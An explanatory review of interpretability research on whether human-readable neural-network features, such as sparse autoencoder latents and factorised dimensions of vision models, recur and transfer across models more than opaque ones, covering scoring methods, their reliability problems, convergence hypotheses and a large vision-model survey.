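# Do interpretable features transfer better than opaque ones across tasks and models?

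## What counts as an interpretable feature, and what counts as transfer

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called internal activations, and computes its output from them. A feature is a property of the input that those activations represent. For example, a language model might have a feature for the text being a court judgment or for a bracket still being open, and an image classifier might have one for a curve bending to the left. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and the property is more strongly present the further the activations extend along that direction. People can name some of these features but cannot interpret others.

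Whether interpretable features transfer better than opaque ones depends a good deal on what "interpretable" and "transfer" mean, and researchers have used both words for several different things. One reason to expect better transfer is that a property that means something to people is probably a real regularity in the world, so a second network trained on data from the same world ought to learn it too. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) started from a version of this idea, the hypothesis that neurons which recur across separately trained models are likely to be interpretable. If the idea holds, an explanation worked out on one model should help with the next.

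### From neurons to sparse dictionaries

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from one proposed cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions have to overlap. For example, a plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold three that are 120 degrees apart. Each feature then interferes a little with the readings of the others, which does little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

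A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary, and each entry, or latent, is a candidate feature. In the form that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 .$$

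Here $x$ is the activation vector, $h$ holds one number per latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_D$ are the latents' directions. The loss is the squared error of the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the entries of $h$, which pushes most entries to zero. Some later designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Dictionaries are big. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for a single layer of the small language model Gemma-2-2B, or 32 for every number in the activation vector.

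In a small example with two-number activations and three latents, the directions are 120 degrees apart: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder and decoder share the same directions, as they did in Cunningham and colleagues' work. The constants $b_E$ and $b_D$ are zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, then $x = (2, 0)$. The encoder's three products are 2, −1 and −1, ReLU leaves $h = (2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $(2, 0)$, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.2. If feature 2 is also present, with strength 1, the activation becomes $(1.5, 0.87)$ and the products become 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so $h = (1.5, 0, 0)$ and $\hat{x} = (1.5, 0)$. The squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.90. The dictionary misses feature 2 and gives feature 1 a strength of 1.5 instead of 2, even though all three of its directions are correct.

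A probe starts with a property somebody has already chosen. For example, one can run a model on a thousand film reviews, half of them favourable, record the activations $x$, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the favourable ones. The weights are then a direction for favourableness. A direction can also be used as a steering vector, by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts an example in which Anthropic researchers forced a latent for "transit infrastructure" in their model Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum value and asked for the best way to the grocery store down the street. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". When Ronge and colleagues tried such steering on the open model Llama 3.1, they found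 it fragile, with results that varied by layer, strength and context.

### Scoring interpretability

The simplest way to measure interpretability is to ask people whether a feature is interpretable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) showed visualisations of features to 16 students with no background in the field, who answered Yes, Maybe or No for each feature. A Yes is easy to give, though, because participants don't have to use their interpretation to predict anything.

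Psychophysics tasks test whether people can predict what activates a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed crowd workers nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images activates it more. The unit's score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 0.5. Across nine vision models, the average was about 0.8 with natural images. But the new images were the most extreme the researchers could find, and performance dropped sharply when they used less extreme ones. The workers also didn't have to describe the unit's role, so a unit can score high without anyone having a description of what it does.

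Neither method copes with a dictionary of 70,000 latents, and this is why most studies of language models now use automated description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out the usual procedure. They record a latent's activations over ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model sees 40 short snippets with the active tokens marked and writes a description, for instance "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". A scoring model then gets the description and 200 snippets. The latent is active in 100 of them, ten from each tenth of its range of strength, and inactive in the other 100. For every snippet the scorer guesses which group it belongs to. One can write the resulting detection score as

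$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active texts accepted}}{\text{all active texts}} + \frac{\text{inactive texts rejected}}{\text{all inactive texts}}\right).$$

If the scorer accepts 70 of the 100 active snippets and rejects 90 of the 100 inactive ones, the score is (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80. When the groups are the same size, this equals the share of correct guesses. When they are unequal, that share is misleading. For a latent active in one text out of a hundred, a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right 99% of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a mean score of 0.72 for dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, with a quarter of descriptions below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. There is no natural cutoff in that range between interpretable and opaque features.

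Two other automated scores are common. In fuzzing, the scoring model judges whether particular tokens have been marked correctly; in simulation, it predicts the strength of the activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the scoring model's task on 30 latents and agreed with it on 97.3% of guesses, but the scores computed from those guesses correlated at only 0.74. Agreement at that level is respectable, but many individual features could still be misranked.

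All of these scores are based on when a feature is active, but some features are easier to describe by what they do. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. Its detection score was 0.6. Following a definition by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, Ronge and colleagues require a human-interpretable feature to activate reliably on a concept and to change the corresponding concept in the output when manipulated. Few large studies apply so strict a standard, and in most of the literature "interpretable" means that a feature scores well on tests of when it is active.

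### How far to trust the scores

A description can fit a latent and score well even if the network has learned nothing interesting. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random ones and fitted SAEs to the activations. The fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained models, particularly at the larger sizes. The scores fell to about chance in a control where every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector.

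Latents from random networks probably score well because a network with random weights still gives the same word a similar activation each time. A latent can therefore respond to a single word, and "the word *return*" describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks concentrated on one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks spread over more tokens in later layers. They claim only that average scores fail to show anything extra that SAEs may find in trained models. Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result by randomising the SAE instead of the model. Dictionaries with directions or activation patterns held at or near random values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones. This complicates questions about transfer, because single-word latents are easy to read, and two models trained on similar text could share them for reasons that have little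 to do with what either has learned.

Fuzzing can give high scores even when the description is ignored. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features, and found that the inactive examples usually had more marks than the active ones. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in the inactive examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without any description, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. Detection avoids this shortcut because it shows the texts without marks. The paper did not show that published rankings of features were wrong, but the level of a fuzzing score means little without a comparison against shuffled descriptions.

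Interpretability scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the describing model or the wording of the description. They measured reliability as the share of all variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. Detection was the steadiest of four metrics, but its reliability across random draws of examples was only 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the larger Apertus-8B. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores hardly changed, with mean detection on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Some of the variation in a feature's score between collections may be genuine,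 since a feature for program code has little to respond to on Wikipedia, but the rankings were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

Noise of that size makes correlations look much weaker than they are. By the standard formula for measurement error, an observed correlation equals the true one times the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.18, a true correlation of 0.5 between readability and transfer would appear as about 0.21, even with a perfect measure of transfer. A study that scores each feature once and finds no link is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Comparisons of large groups are more trustworthy.

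### Three things that go by the name "opaque"

Experimenters sometimes compare readable features with random directions, which are arbitrary vectors in the space of activations. Cunningham and colleagues used this comparison to check their SAEs, and the SAE latents scored higher. The comparison is a sound way to check that a method has found some structure, but random directions are close to useless as a stand-in for opaque features because the network may not use them at all. They also fail some tests of transfer by construction. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.04 in absolute value, far below the 0.7 that researchers often require to count two latents as the same feature.

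An undescribed feature affects the network's output, but no person or model has found a description that predicts when it is active. The label is provisional. The reputation latent, for example, looks opaque in a detection test but becomes readable once somebody looks at its effects. A better describing model might find descriptions for other undescribed features.

Other patterns are opaque because people cannot see them, and a better description would not change that. For example, an image may contain faint regularities in its pixels that predict the correct label, even though changes too small for anyone to notice would destroy them. Researchers call these non-robust features.

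Undescribed features and imperceptible patterns are both fair comparisons for readable features, because the network uses the former and the latter predict the label. Either could in principle appear in a second network or survive a change of data, so a lower transfer rate than that of readable features would be informative. But we have no reason to expect the same result for both. A pattern in the pixels is available to every network trained on those images, whereas an undescribed feature might be peculiar to one model or an artifact of one dictionary.

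### Three senses of "transfers better"

"Transfer" can refer to at least three tests. The first measures universality, the degree to which a feature reappears in independently trained models. Gurnee and colleagues distinguished four levels of universality, from shared behaviour down to shared components, and looked for pairs of neurons in different models that activate on the same inputs. The second test measures portability, which is how well a feature found in one model works in another after a learned map, or stitch, carries it over. For example, one can multiply a steering vector from model A by the map's matrix, add the result to model B's activations and check whether B's behaviour changes as A's did. The third test keeps the model and changes the data, for example by applying a probe fitted on film reviews to restaurant reviews. The difference between the two datasets is called a distribution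 shift.

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose every hospital in a training set prints its name in the corner of its X-rays, and one of them treats mostly severe cases. Any network trained on those images may learn to use the name. The feature is readable, it recurs, and a stitch could probably carry it across, yet it fails at hospitals outside the training set. A direction may also transfer when no single latent in the other model matches it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on one model from different random starting points and found that latents which did not recur individually still lay in a region of activation space that did. The SAEs had divided the same region differently. If two models share a region in this way, a linear map can carry the direction across.

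A good enough map between two models will transfer any direction, interpretable or not. Tests of portability therefore need random directions as a control. If these transfer as well as the interpretable features, the transfer is due to the map, not to interpretability.

### Frequency and importance

Readable and opaque features differ in more than readability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that "frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable" when researchers retrain an SAE. Either frequency or semantic clarity might explain that stability.

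Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2 and separated latents that reappeared in nearly every run from those that reappeared in almost none. The recurring latents had higher detection scores, but they were also active on more tokens, 0.44% on average against 0.18% for the rest. Frequency alone could produce recurrence, because a common feature gives the SAE more examples to learn from. Korznikov and colleagues saw this effect in artificial data with 3,200 known features of very unequal frequency. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all from the most frequent. Frequency also affects which features get scored. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples per feature, they lost half the features on Apertus-8B, presumably the rare ones.

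When Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much damage deleting latents does, they corrected for frequency by removing four non-recurring latents for every recurring one. Comparisons of detection scores also need a frequency correction, but it will not always go in the same direction, because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are active less often than others in their layer.

Those universal neurons also have larger weights, which suggests that they matter more to the network. Importance is therefore the other confounder, because a feature the model depends on heavily might recur for that reason, whether or not it is interpretable. But importance is hard to measure. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsen without them and expected the highest-ranked latents to recur most. In five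 models, the 50 most important latents found a match in another training run only 5 to 11% of the time, against 47 to 63% for the dictionary as a whole. This happened because a few enormous activations put most of the variation along a single direction, which each run represented with a different set of latents. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, between 73 and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. A study that used the uncorrected ranking to control for importance would have adjusted its results the wrong way.

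## Theoretical reasons to expect a difference, and reasons to doubt it

Frequency and importance might explain why readable features recur, but there are also theoretical reasons to expect a link between readability and transfer. The argument depends on two claims, first that separately trained networks converge on the same features, and second that people can understand most of the features these networks share. Nearly all the published work on this argument is about convergence.

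### Three arguments for convergence

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality, the claim that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across models and tasks. Networks trained on natural photographs reliably learn Gabor filters in their first layer, which respond to stripes of a particular width and angle. The paper argues that later layers contain meaningful features too, and that these should also recur, since it would be odd if only the first layer were similar across networks. Olah and colleagues found two kinds of later feature that recurred in four architectures, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The latter respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other, and probably help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that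 two features can be highly correlated and still differ, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a broader claim, that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data, even images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue from three premises:

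1. Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, so broad training narrows the options.
2. If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to reach it.
3. Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, so spare capacity should not drive them apart.

If all three hold, bigger and more general models should represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

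For one idealised case Huh and colleagues have a proof. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, which no other event produces. In contrastive learning, a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations that don't. At the optimum, its vectors $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ for two observations satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c ,$$

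where $c$ is a constant. If $a$ makes up 1% of observations in general but 50% of those near $b$, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. Pictures and sentences are just two sets of labels for the same events, so a network trained on either arrives at 3.9.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this depends on every sensor being a deterministic one-to-one function of events. Real sensors lose information, and a photograph can't convey a belief in free speech, for example. Huh and colleagues concede that the proof strictly holds only in the one-to-one case. They suggest that in other cases the information two inputs share limits how closely networks can align, and they found that language and vision models did align better when the captions were more detailed.

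Rotating all of a network's vectors leaves every product $f(a)\cdot f(b)$ unchanged, so two networks can satisfy the equation perfectly even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. The result is therefore a better argument for portability through a linear map than for the universality of single features.

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide variety of learners will use approximately the same summaries of physical systems. Wentworth (2021) argues in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, for example, but its angle is enough to predict what it does to the rest of the gearbox. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) spells out a second premise, that most learners need to predict similar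 things. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, because the effects of that movement are lost in noise before they could reach the mouse.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a version of this for two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each learner has a hidden variable, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given its value. Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever such variable Bob uses, if and only if $X_1$ alone determines Alice's variable and $X_2$ alone does too. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable. The temperature of a gas meets these conditions because it can be determined from any large chunk of the gas and, given the temperature, the details of two distant chunks are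 independent. The theorem also allows for small errors in the conditions.

### From shared features to readable ones

Wentworth treats "human-compatibility" as a separate empirical claim that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. The reasoning is that people learned from the same world as the networks, so the features that many learners find should include the ones people have words for. Unlike a feature nobody can describe, a feature with a name is known to have been learned by at least one other kind of learner, which is some evidence that the next network will learn it too.

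There is some evidence that people's representations converge with those of neural networks. Huh and colleagues cite work showing that networks' activations resemble brain activity, and they found that distances between colours learned purely from text resemble the distances people perceive. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives further testable predictions, for instance that larger models and models trained on a broader set of tasks should match brain recordings better. But the resemblance has other possible causes. Huh and colleagues note that designers often aim for systems that reason as people do. One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that a network trained to predict English captions must learn the concepts of English. This is a serious complication for language models, which could share people's concepts simply because they were trained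 on what people wrote.

The same discussion includes doubts about whether even people share the same concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars, and anthropologists had great difficulty working out what they meant. Wentworth replied that different minds can use different natural abstractions (islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow), but that these abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have the concept of snow have the same one.

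Transfer depends heavily on whether the possible features are discrete. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a system that tracks a weighted sum of a gear's speed and temperature instead of either one separately. The weights can vary smoothly, so there are infinitely many such sums. If networks learn mixtures like these, they may all keep the same information but each represent it along different, uninterpretable directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found what looks like a similar pattern, in which regions of activation space recur when individual latents don't, although the mixing there came from the SAEs.

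### Two patterns, one of them invisible

Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs in a set of photographs, half of each. Ear shape points to the right animal in 90% of them. So does a faint grid of pixels, slightly brighter or darker than their neighbours, that nobody can see. The two patterns make their errors independently. Write $a = 1$ if the ears point to a cat and $a = -1$ if they point to a dog, and define $b$ in the same way for the grid. The best possible prediction is then

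$$\log\frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{dog})} = 2.2\,a + 2.2\,b ,$$

where 2.2 is the logarithm of 0.9/0.1. A network that uses only one of the patterns can get its average loss (the cross-entropy that classifiers usually minimise) down to 0.33. With both it can reach 0.18, so training pushes it to use both, and with equal weight.

This calculation does not depend on whether people can see a pattern. The convergence argument applies to the grid as well as the ears, because both help with the task and larger networks are more likely to find both. If the grid covers the whole image, it also has the redundancy that Wentworth and Lorell require, since any large patch reveals it. The argument therefore predicts that both patterns will recur in a second network trained on these photographs. It favours interpretable features only so far as they are predictive. Experiments on non-robust features test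 this prediction with real images.

A preference for simple solutions could determine which of the two features the network learns, but it wouldn't necessarily favour the ears. A fixed grid is easy to detect, perhaps easier than an ear that can appear at any angle.

The example is less damaging to the argument when the opaque feature is one that nobody has described yet. High-low frequency detectors recurred in several networks although Olah and colleagues had not anticipated them, and they turned out to be simple once studied. If people have the same evidence as the network and still can't describe a feature, it may well be peculiar to that network, but in this example people lacked that evidence because they never saw the grid.

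### Objections to convergence itself

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that network width and depth can both inflate similarity scores. Wider networks have more dimensions that can correlate by chance, so some scores rise with width even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

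Gröger and colleagues corrected for both in 204 pairs of vision and language models. They shuffled which caption belonged to which image, repeated the whole analysis, including the search over layers, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. For linear CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two representations, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So as language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models in which inputs are close together, but there is little evidence that the overall geometry also becomes more similar.

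Gröger and colleagues describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation, which seems fair, since Huh and colleagues' main experiments used nearest neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that the reported alignment may partly reflect random or spurious correlations. The shuffling partly answers this, because purely random correlations would survive the shuffle. But the agreement is modest. Huh and colleagues' best score between language and vision was about 0.16 out of 1, which means that the two models share an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours for each input. Chance alone gives about 0.1 shared neighbours for a single pair of layers and 1,024 inputs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment.

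A different objection is that identical behaviour doesn't require similar features. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw effectively the same picture of a skull by computing a colour for each pixel position. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the picture. In the bred network, symmetry appeared in early layers, separate neurons corresponded to parts such as the mouth and eyes, and changing a single weight could open the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, the neurons showed a disorderly patchwork, and changing weights distorted the skull. The researchers found no tidier structure when they examined combinations of neurons instead of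 single ones.

The usual reply is that more data would merge the fragments. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, whereas GPT-4 managed every category. Kumar and colleagues answer that GPT-4 may have better coverage but still have the fragments, and that data will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge. They suggest training on two, four or eight skulls to see whether symmetry emerges, but leave this to future work. Until somebody does it, the skull is weak evidence about large models, because Huh and colleagues' argument allows many solutions to a task as narrow as drawing a single picture. The comparison shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee shared features, but the two networks came from different training processes, so it doesn't show how much two networks trained by gradient descent would differ.

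### Three rival hypotheses

If interpretable features do transfer better, interpretability itself may be the reason, because a feature that represents one thing, separately from others, may be easier to reuse. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with networks that compute $|x|$. They built some by hand so that one weight set the slope on both sides of zero, and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly trained each network to a new slope and back, using only positive $x$. The hand-built networks lost much less of what they had computed for negative $x$. The Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on images, and training new networks to copy their internal representations also reduced forgetting. However, the benefit depends on the new task fitting the old structure, and too large a change in slope could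 break even a hand-built network.

In those networks, readability and good organisation occur together, so the organisation might cause both the readability and the resistance to forgetting. This is an instance of the common-cause hypothesis, that some other factor makes a feature both readable and transferable. That factor could be frequency. It could also be semantic content, since a feature that tracks a real regularity in the world is useful to many networks and is also likely to have a name. In the cats and dogs example, predictive strength accounts for transfer, and visibility has no additional effect.

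The link between interpretability and transfer could also be an artefact of how researchers find and score features. When an SAE learns a latent badly, the latent may respond to unrelated inputs, which makes it hard to describe and unlikely to match anything in another run, even if the network's underlying feature is clear and universal. SAEs also find single-word latents in random networks, and these could look both interpretable and universal even though the networks have learned nothing.

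A simple correlation between readability and recurrence fits all three hypotheses, and each of them may be partly true. They make different predictions about more specific tests:

| Test | Interpretability helps | Common cause | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare readable and opaque features of equal frequency, importance and content | Readable ones still transfer better | The gap closes | The gap depends on the dictionary and the score |
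| Make features more readable while holding those properties fixed | Transfer improves | No change | Scores may change, but transfer to new tasks doesn't |
| Compare visible and invisible patterns that predict equally well | Visible ones transfer better | Both transfer equally well | Both transfer equally well |
| Find the features by another method, such as probes | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |

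## Surveys of independently trained models: are the recurring features the readable ones?

A direct way to test whether readable features recur is to collect many networks that differ in design and training, extract features from each, measure how consistently each feature reappears in the others, and have people judge which features make sense. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this with 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*.

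### Fifty dimensions from each model

The collection includes 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 networks of other designs. Some learned to classify labelled photographs, some to match pictures with captions, and some learned from pictures alone. Mahner and colleagues ran all of them on the same 22,248 photographs from the THINGS database, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. They recorded activations from each network's last layer before the output.

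Activations from two networks are hard to compare directly, because the networks differ in size and no neuron in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. One way round this is to train a single sparse autoencoder on several vision models at once, but matching thousands of latents across 162 models would be unwieldy. Mahner and colleagues instead compared the models through the similarities between photographs. If $z_i$ is a model's activation vector for photograph $i$, the similarity of photographs $i$ and $j$ in that model is

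$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant $\sigma$ was usually a little under half the median distance between photographs, so a typical pair has a similarity of around 0.1.

The next step approximates each table of similarities $S$ as closely as possible by $WW^\top$, where $W$ is a table of non-negative loadings with one row per photograph and one column for each of 50 dimensions. Each dimension on which two photographs both have a positive loading adds the product of those loadings to their similarity. For example, suppose a strawberry has a loading of 0.7 on a food dimension and 0.5 on a red one, a tomato has 0.6 on both, and a fire engine has 0 and 0.6. The strawberry's similarity to the tomato is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.72, and its similarity to the fire engine is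 0.30. Since every dimension is a list of loadings for the same photographs, dimensions from different models can be compared directly.

To score a dimension's universality, Mahner and colleagues paired the 50 dimensions of its model one-to-one with those of each other model, choosing the pairing with the highest total agreement. They measured agreement by the squared cosine similarity $s$ of the two lists of loadings. Two lists of non-negative numbers always agree to some extent, and more so if they have few zeros, so the researchers also shuffled the photographs 1,000 times, repeated the matching, and took the 95th percentile of the shuffled agreements as a threshold $a$. The universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is the average over the other 161 models:

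$$u_{m,k} = \frac{1}{161}\sum_{m' \neq m} \max\left(0, \frac{s - a}{1 - a}\right).$$

If a dimension and its partner have an agreement of 0.46 and the threshold is 0.10, for instance, that pair contributes 0.40.

Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, with a mean of about 0.20. Repeated factorisations of a single model agreed with each other at a median of only 0.84, so 0.54 is higher than it looks, but even the most universal dimensions are far from identical across models. 80% of models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and one in the bottom quarter.

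Some of this agreement could come from the photographs or the networks' architecture. Mahner and colleagues tested for this with random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks. Noise and pixels both scored about 0.03 against the trained models, and untrained networks scored 0.047. However, untrained networks compared only with one another had a mean score of 0.223, slightly higher than for trained networks. Networks can therefore share dimensions without learning anything, much as SAEs find single-word latents in random language models. But trained networks mostly share different dimensions from the ones untrained networks share, so training must account for most of the agreement among trained networks.

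### What people saw in them

The 8,100 dimensions include many near-duplicates, so Mahner and colleagues grouped them into 1,059 clusters and had people rate the most central dimension in each. Raters saw the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on that dimension, with at most one from each kind of object. They judged whether the photographs shared a concept ("semantic"), an appearance ("visual"), both or neither. Of 570 participants, 432 passed an attention check.

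The majority label was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones, 80% of which were labeled "semantic" or "both". A dimension whose photograph grid showed food had a universality score of 0.30, while one that all ten raters labeled "neither" scored 0.01.

These percentages give the chance that a universal dimension is readable, but the question here is whether a readable dimension is more likely to be universal. The paper also reports correlations, which apply in both directions. The share of raters who found a dimension interpretable had a rank correlation of 0.55 with its universality. That is strong for such noisy ratings, and the true correlation may be stronger, because a typical rater agreed with the majority label on only about two thirds of dimensions.

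A more systematic problem is that raters may see a theme in any group of photographs that includes a few animals. The design may also have made some dimensions look less readable than they are. For example, a dimension for musical instruments would run out of different instruments before filling the grid's 64 places, and the rest would look unrelated.

Two checks that don't use the human labels gave similar results. In the first, Mahner and colleagues used only a language model's representations of object names to predict each dimension's loadings on held-out kinds of object. Dimensions that were predicted more accurately tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.62. The accuracy of predictions from colour, contrast, edges and other simple image statistics was unrelated to universality. In the second, three multimodal language models described each grid in free text, and two models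 then scored the descriptions for conceptual and visual content. The conceptual scores correlated with universality at 0.64 and the visual scores at 0.40.

### Readability, content and importance

Object categories are most likely to appear in the penultimate layer of an image classifier, and they have names. The link between universality and readability might therefore be due to content, with readability only a side effect. To test this, Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, with new ratings of 2,098 dimensions. The table shows the mean universality at each depth and how strongly universality correlates with the share of raters who found a dimension interpretable in any way and with the share who saw a concept in it.

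| Relative depth | Mean universality | Correlation with share finding it interpretable | Correlation with share seeing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.349 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.196 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

At the earliest depth, raters labelled only 3% of dimensions "semantic" and 14% "both". Universality was still clearly related to interpretability there, but had essentially no correlation with the share of purely "semantic" votes. Names for objects can't explain this relationship, so readable dimensions seem to be more universal even when the readable property is a colour or a texture.

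Content matters more at the penultimate layer. The proportion of dimensions labeled "visual" was about the same at every level of universality, so these visually readable dimensions were about as universal as the average dimension, more so than unreadable dimensions but less so than conceptual ones. Category consistency, the share of a dimension's variation between kinds of object rather than between photographs of the same kind, also correlated with universality (0.63). In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds, compared with about 29% in the least universal tenth.

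This gives some support to the common-cause hypothesis, with conceptual content as the cause. The early-layer results suggest that object categories aren't the only such cause, but those results can't separate readability from the usefulness of simple visual properties such as colour.

Importance does not seem to explain why the shared dimensions are also the readable ones, at least by this survey's measure. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the model's similarities. This loss barely correlated with universality (0.01), so dimensions peculiar to one model account for about as much of its similarity structure as shared ones. A large part of what these models represent is therefore both unshared and hard to read. The measure is limited, though, because a dimension can account for many similarities between photographs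 and still have little effect on the model's output.

The factorisation could produce part of the link, as in the artefact hypothesis. When repeated factorisations of one model disagree about a dimension, that dimension is unlikely to match anything in another model, and it may also be an arbitrary blend that no rater could name. Most dimensions were fairly stable, with three quarters scoring above about 0.75 for agreement between repeated factorisations, but some scored as low as 0.23. The least stable dimensions may well overlap with the least universal ones. Comparing readable and unreadable dimensions of equal stability would show how much of the link comes from instability.

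One-to-one matching can also give low scores to dimensions whose information both models share. If one model has a single dimension for food and another has separate ones for fruit and cooked dishes, the food dimension can match only one of them and scores low. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs divide shared regions differently in this way. Mahner and colleagues chose strict matching to test whether the same individual dimension recurs. Their result concerns universality only in that narrow sense, and an unreadable dimension could still transfer between models through a linear map.

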